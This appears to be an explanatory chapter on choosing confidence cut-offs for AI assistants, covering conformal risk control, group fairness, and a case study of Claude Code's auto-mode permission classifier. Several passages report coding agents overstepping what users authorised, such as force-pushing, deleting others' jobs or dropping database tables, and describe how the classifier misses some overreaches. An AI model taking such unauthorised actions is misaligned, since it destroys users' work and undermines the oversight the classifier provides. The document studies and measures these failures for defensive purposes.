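Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a cut-off with a mathematical guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed it for any model, however badly calibrated. In its simplest form, a developer would use it as follows:

1. Decide on the largest acceptable share of requests that may end in a false attribution, and call it *α*.
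2. Collect *n* test cases, each with the model's score and the person's real answer.
3. For each possible cut-off, count the false attributions the assistant would have made, and call this number *k*.
4. Choose the lowest cut-off for which (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no more than *α*, and at which no higher cut-off would do worse.

The added 1 is a safety margin that counts the next request as an error. With 1,000 test cases and an *α* of 2%, the cut-off may allow up to 19 false attributions. With fewer than 49 cases at the same *α*, no cut-off qualifies based on its test results, so the assistant should always ask.

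The method guarantees that the chance of a false attribution on the next request is at most *α*. This holds even for a poor model, which gets a higher cut-off, so the AI asks the person more often. The method can also give some mistakes more weight than others, so that wrongly sharing a medical record counts for more than wrongly sharing a film preference.

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee holds only on average, across both possible next cases and possible test samples. A developer with an unlucky sample may set the cut-off too low and never know. The guarantee also applies to requests as a whole, so it doesn't ensure that the least certain action meets the threshold, or that the error rate for financial data is 2%.

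The 2% is also a share of all requests, so for an assistant that acts on only 10% of them, it allows errors in 20% of its actions. Most developers would rather control the error rate among actions, but the original method can't do that because it requires a measure of harm that never rises when the cut-off does. The error rate among actions can rise. If 5 of an assistant's 100 actions are unwelcome, and a higher cut-off removes 40 welcome actions and no unwelcome ones, the rate goes from 5% to 8.3%.

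Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the method to this case. The guarantee depends on how far the cut-off moves when the developer removes a single test case. The error rate among actions will be close to the target if the cut-off hardly moves, but the developer has to allow a larger margin if it jumps. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) offers a guarantee that still holds when the developer uses the same data to pick the cut-off from a fixed list. This guarantee also sets a minimum for how often the system acts. Neither approach makes the remaining cases safe, and *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) leaves them to a fallback such as human review. For an assistant, that means asking the user or holding back.

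All versions of the basic method assume that the test cases and the next case are exchangeable, meaning that the next case could equally well have been any of the test cases. Real products can easily break this assumption, for example when new users join, the developer updates the model, or the assistant starts handling bank accounts as well as calendars. If the developer knows how the mix of requests has changed, Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to correct for it by giving more weight to the kinds of test case that have become more common. This works only if people's answers to each kind of request have stayed the same. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) develops a version of the method for data that aren't exchangeable.

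Repeated answers from the same person make the test sample smaller than it looks. The 7,563 decisions in the permission test came from 181 people, about 42 each. Treating them as 7,563 separate cases with an *α* of 1% would allow 74 false attributions. But the cut-off will be applied to new people, so the relevant sample size is 181. If the developer treats each person as one case, scored by the share of their requests that ended in a false attribution, the average score has to be 0.45% or lower to guarantee 1% for the next person.

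### Separate cut-offs for people who are harder to predict

In the permission test, 37% of users had no false attributions. Average accuracy was 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth of users, compared with 97.6% for the best-predicted fifth. Chance explains only part of that gap. If the predictor were 85% accurate for everyone, with 42 decisions each, the bottom fifth would still average about 77%. The badly predicted users tended to have shorter records and to give less consistent answers across different parts of their lives.

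Raising the cut-off for everyone may not help the people who need it most. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five image and text datasets. Average accuracy always rose as the models declined more cases, but the group with the lowest accuracy often gained little. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, declining half the cases raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. In a test of identifying hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell, because the model's most confident predictions for that group were wrong.

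This could easily happen with photo folders. An assistant might learn that people don't want large folders they haven't opened for years. A professional photographer's archive is large and rarely opened, so the assistant would be very confident that the photographer wants it deleted. With a higher cut-off, the assistant would spare other users' small, recent folders but still delete the archive.

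The argument for separate cut-offs is that they can give everyone the same threshold. If a score of 0.95 means a 96% chance of endorsement for most users but only 84% for photographers, a shared cut-off of 0.95 gives photographers less protection. A higher cut-off for photographers would correct this if the scores rank their likelihood of endorsement well enough. If the scores don't, as in the hair-colour test, the assistant should always ask photographers until the developer has a better model.

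One argument against separate cut-offs is that they need more data. At a threshold of 0.99, ten groups would require about 3,000 error-free actions instead of 300. *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups* (2024) shows the effect of too little data on methods that list enough possible answers to include the right one most of the time. In one experiment with 200 cases, calibrating every subgroup separately produced lists averaging almost four answers, while a single shared calibration averaged fewer than two. With 5,000 cases, the averages were 1.3 and 1.1.

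Separate cut-offs may also replace one kind of unfairness with another. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) describes experiments in which people used such lists to make decisions. Making the lists equally reliable for every group meant giving longer, less helpful lists for the groups that were harder to predict, which led to unequal results. The paper recommends making the lists equally long instead. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) similarly argues that fairness should be judged by what finally happens to people rather than by whether an intermediate tool is equally reliable. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) adds that models tend to be least certain about under-represented groups, so leaving uncertain cases to people isn't neutral between groups.

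For an assistant, a longer list corresponds to more questions. Users who are hard to predict would find the assistant less convenient, and might start approving requests without reading them. For irreversible actions, this is usually better than losing data they wanted to keep. For minor actions, where an extra question can do more harm than an occasional mistake, a shared cut-off is easier to defend. In either case, the developer should publish coverage as well as error rates for each group, since a low error rate may only mean that the assistant keeps asking.

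The choice of groups matters as much as the cut-offs. Grouping people by race or religion requires the developer to collect or guess sensitive facts, and it doesn't account for people who are unusual for their group. Grouping users by how many queries they have already answered is a better place to start. Giving the permission predictor a user's answers to one to four earlier queries lowered the share of refusals it wrongly approved from about 31% to 25.4%. An assistant could therefore begin with a high cut-off for every new user and lower it as their answers accumulate. Wu and colleagues also suggest setting cut-offs by user or by type of request. They further suggest never automating decisions about data on which people disagree widely, such as account passwords, a rule that requires no information about who the user is.

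## Checking a cut-off in use: automatic approval in a coding agent

A cut-off that passed its tests can still fail in use. Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, is a useful case because both Anthropic and outside researchers have measured its errors. Without auto mode, the user must approve most commands before Claude Code runs them. In auto mode, a second language model, the classifier, judges whether the user authorised the command. Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default for most individual plans in August. According to Anthropic's current documentation, new terminal sessions now start in auto mode on every plan.

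### How auto mode sorts actions

Auto mode handles an action in one of three ways, depending mainly on how much harm it could do:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do specific commands that the user has already allowed.
2. Edits to files in the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them later with version control, which records every change.
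3. The classifier judges almost everything else, including most shell commands and anything that reaches the internet.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same evidence before deciding. Neither stage receives the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could get a bad action approved.

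Anthropic gives the example of a user who said "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block this, because the job might belong to someone else.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

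In auto mode, the classifier should also never approve sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This rule depends only on the kind of action, so applying it doesn't require predicting what anyone wants.

### The first error rates

In March, Anthropic calculated that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions in its employees' sessions. The classifier missed 17% of overreaches, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised, but that rate comes from only 52 real cases.

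The classifier missed 9 of the 52 overreaches, or 17%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 30%. The 17% may be too low because, in every case Anthropic found, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out overreaches that nobody noticed, which the classifier may also be more likely to miss.

The share of automatic approvals that users would object to depends on how often the agent oversteps, as well as on these two figures. Suppose it oversteps in 10 of every 10,000 actions. The classifier would let through about 2 of those 10, so more than 99.9% of the actions it allowed would be welcome. It would block the other 8 along with about 40 ordinary actions, so five out of six blocks would be mistaken.

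The results for each stage show what Anthropic gave up to keep wrongful blocks rare.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

In the same 10,000 actions, the second stage prevents about 810 wrongful blocks and lets through about one more overreach. This is a net improvement if an overreach is less than about 780 times as bad as a wrongful block.

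A single wrongful block does little harm here, because the agent usually finds another way after one retry. If a retry takes ten seconds and repairing an overreach takes someone eight hours, the overreach is nearly 2,900 times as bad. On those figures, Anthropic should have kept the stricter first stage.

But wrongful blocks do little harm only while they are rare. At a wrongful-block rate of 8.5%, a session would reach 20 wrongful blocks after about 235 ordinary actions, and Claude Code would go back to the prompts that auto mode was meant to replace. At 0.4%, that would take about 5,000 actions. If users approve those prompts by habit, a stricter classifier could protect them less.

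### Approval that doesn't cover the action

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had approved the action. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might then force-push, which the user never mentioned. Force-pushing replaces the shared version of the code and can erase other people's work. In other cases, the user had approved one similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

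A command can also do more than the user knows. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks that auto mode allowed when the researchers ran it with a substitute classifier model. In one, the user asked the agent to run a deployment tool, which also overwrote the project's source code. In the other, a database update also deleted three tables. The agent ran the command the user had requested, but the user had probably endorsed only some of the command's effects. The paper proposes running commands in an isolated environment first and judging a short report of their effects. With that report, the approver blocked both commands, and the agent found safe ways to finish the tasks.

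Anthropic's documentation now defines approval narrowly. A user who wants to lift a block has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" isn't enough without the name of the branch. One approval covers one action unless the user says otherwise. Prohibitions are broader, so after a user says "don't push", the classifier should block every push until the user lifts the ban.

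Reading permission narrowly and prohibition broadly sensibly gives false attributions more weight. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space. If this removes the message containing the ban, the classifier no longer has access to it. The documentation therefore recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

### Requests that leave the limits unclear

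Anthropic warned in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it let through well over half of the unauthorised actions. They attribute this result to a workload very different from Anthropic's.

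A later test helps explain why. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked three coding agents to do tasks such as deleting old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, only the user's own files were in scope for deletion, but the request didn't include that limit. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions its agent attempted (54%). The equivalent checks in OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code approved 93% and 80%.

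Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A miss rate on such actions depends heavily on who decided which actions were out of scope. A user who didn't mind whose files the agent deleted would have considered the same deletions correct.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request saying what the agent could change. When Claude Code's classifier classified the same actions again, its misses fell from 16 of 24 to 2, and its wrongful blocks fell from 42% to 2%. The better information reduced both errors, whereas moving a cut-off normally reduces one and increases the other. When the three agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none attempted an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

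Real users will write less complete instructions than researchers who already know the correct answers, and agents don't reliably ask for what is missing. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents working from vague instructions without confirmation crossed at least one boundary in 56–68% of the runs in which they acted. Auto mode may make this worse, because it encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. Asking the user one question about limits at the start of a task could prevent more errors than improving the classifier.

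### How people compare

Before auto mode, users were supposed to catch the agent's overreaches through approval prompts. They approve 97% of single steps but reject 39% of plans, which suggests that many don't read the prompts for single steps. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study to measure how well people review individual commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

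| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Adding the testers' review to the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers also caught fewer as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

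The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. The commands were also clearly dangerous, while the hardest real cases depend on what the user meant. The study measured only how often dangerous commands were allowed, not how often safe ones were blocked. A classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands, so the separate 0.4% figure matters.

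Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This evidence comes from real work, but users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and people who choose auto mode may use it for safer tasks. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flag. If the systems flagged twice as many harmless sessions in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would fall by nearly half without any improvement in safety.

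### Whether that makes the error rate acceptable

These comparisons are a good reason to change the default. Most people weren't reviewing commands carefully, and for them the classifier is probably a large improvement. Anthropic makes a similar argument about the 17% of overreaches the classifier misses. It says the classifier is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. Out of 100 overreaches, a careful developer might let through 5, while the classifier would let through about 17.

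The product's design also partly explains users' poor performance. Claude Code can ask for dozens or hundreds of approvals, mostly for routine commands, so users click through them without reading, as they do with cookie banners. Since users reject so many plans, they might do much better if they were asked only a few important questions. Anthropic's study compared auto mode only with the old prompts, so it doesn't show that automatic approval is better than asking less often and more clearly.

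The comparison also counts errors per command, but auto mode lets agents work for longer. The testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands and the classifier allowed 11%, so the benefit would disappear if agents in auto mode attempted about eight times as many dangerous commands.

As with surrogates, beating the human alternative isn't enough to make an error rate acceptable. Anthropic ran or commissioned these comparisons, and it benefits when customers let agents do more work. But it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and it states in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". The classifier would probably do better than an inattentive user on a production database too, so Anthropic must also be considering how much damage a mistake would do. It is right to do so, because the same miss rate can be acceptable for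 a personal project and too high for a hospital's servers.

### Small errors over many actions

An error rate that seems negligible for one action can be a serious problem over a long session. If each action has a 0.1% chance of being a false attribution, the chance of at least one in 1,000 actions is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%.

| Chance of error per action | In 100 actions | In 1,000 actions | In 10,000 actions |
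|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

To keep the chance of any error in 1,000 actions below 5%, a developer would need an error rate of about 1 in 20,000 actions. If an agent oversteps in 10 of every 10,000 actions and the classifier misses 17% of those, the chance of at least one miss is about 16% in 1,000 actions and 82% in 10,000.

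These figures assume that errors are independent. If an agent has misunderstood the whole task, it may make ten related mistakes in one session and none in the next nine. Fewer users would then be affected, but each would have a much bigger problem. A developer should therefore set an error limit for a typical session or month of use as well as for each action, with a separate, stricter limit for errors that the user can't undo.

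### Finding the errors that leave no record

Manual approval produced a record of what users said about each action, even if many of them clicked without reading. Auto mode removes most of that record because users aren't asked about actions the classifier allows. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries something else, and the user may never say whether they wanted the original action.

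Claude Code lists recently blocked actions, and users can approve them there. These approvals reveal some missed endorsements, but only from users who check the list and still want the action. Anthropic may also find fewer new overreaches for its tests, because some of the 52 cases came from employees refusing an action, and its employees now use auto mode by default.

The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, so the 17% describes an older version. After a model change, someone monitoring only misses could also wrongly conclude that the classifier had improved. When Yang and colleagues switched Claude Code's classifier to the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the new model refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

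Developers can get the missing evidence by asking users about a small random sample of actions, whatever the classifier decided. Random selection avoids the bias in complaint logs. Developers should ask about an action the classifier would allow before it runs, but they can ask about a blocked action after the block, for example, "Auto mode stopped Claude from deleting these three branches. Did you want them deleted?"

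Each question interrupts someone, so it makes sense to ask more often where errors are more likely. In Anthropic's March figures, about three-fifths of the missed overreaches were actions that the first stage had flagged and the second stage then allowed. Only about 8% of ordinary actions follow that route, so an action that does is about 18 times as likely to be an overreach as one that the first stage allowed. This estimate also depends on just 52 cases.

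A developer could ask users about 1 in 100 of the flagged-then-allowed actions and 1 in 2,000 of those that passed immediately. Each objection would count as 100 or 2,000 errors, respectively, in the estimated total. A user would get only about 13 questions per 10,000 actions. The developer would learn very little from one user's answers, but 1,000 users with 10,000 actions each would provide nearly 13,000 answers.

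The questions won't help if people answer them by reflex. If users objected to only 13.6% of unwanted actions, as the testers did with dangerous commands, three recorded objections would mean about 22 unwanted actions. The questions should be rare, look different from ordinary permission prompts, and state what the action would do. Volunteers could also agree to see an occasional fake dangerous command, which would never run, so the developer can measure how carefully they read.

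Before collecting answers, the developer should decide what result would lead to a change. Suppose the target is no more than 1 unwanted action in 1,000, and users answer questions about 3,000 allowed actions chosen with equal probability. A system that exactly met the target would draw about 3 objections on average, and 8 or more only about 1% of the time. Eight objections would be a good reason to require approval for the affected kinds of action until the developer finds the cause. After changing the agent or the classifier, the developer should restart the count, because the earlier answers describe a different system.
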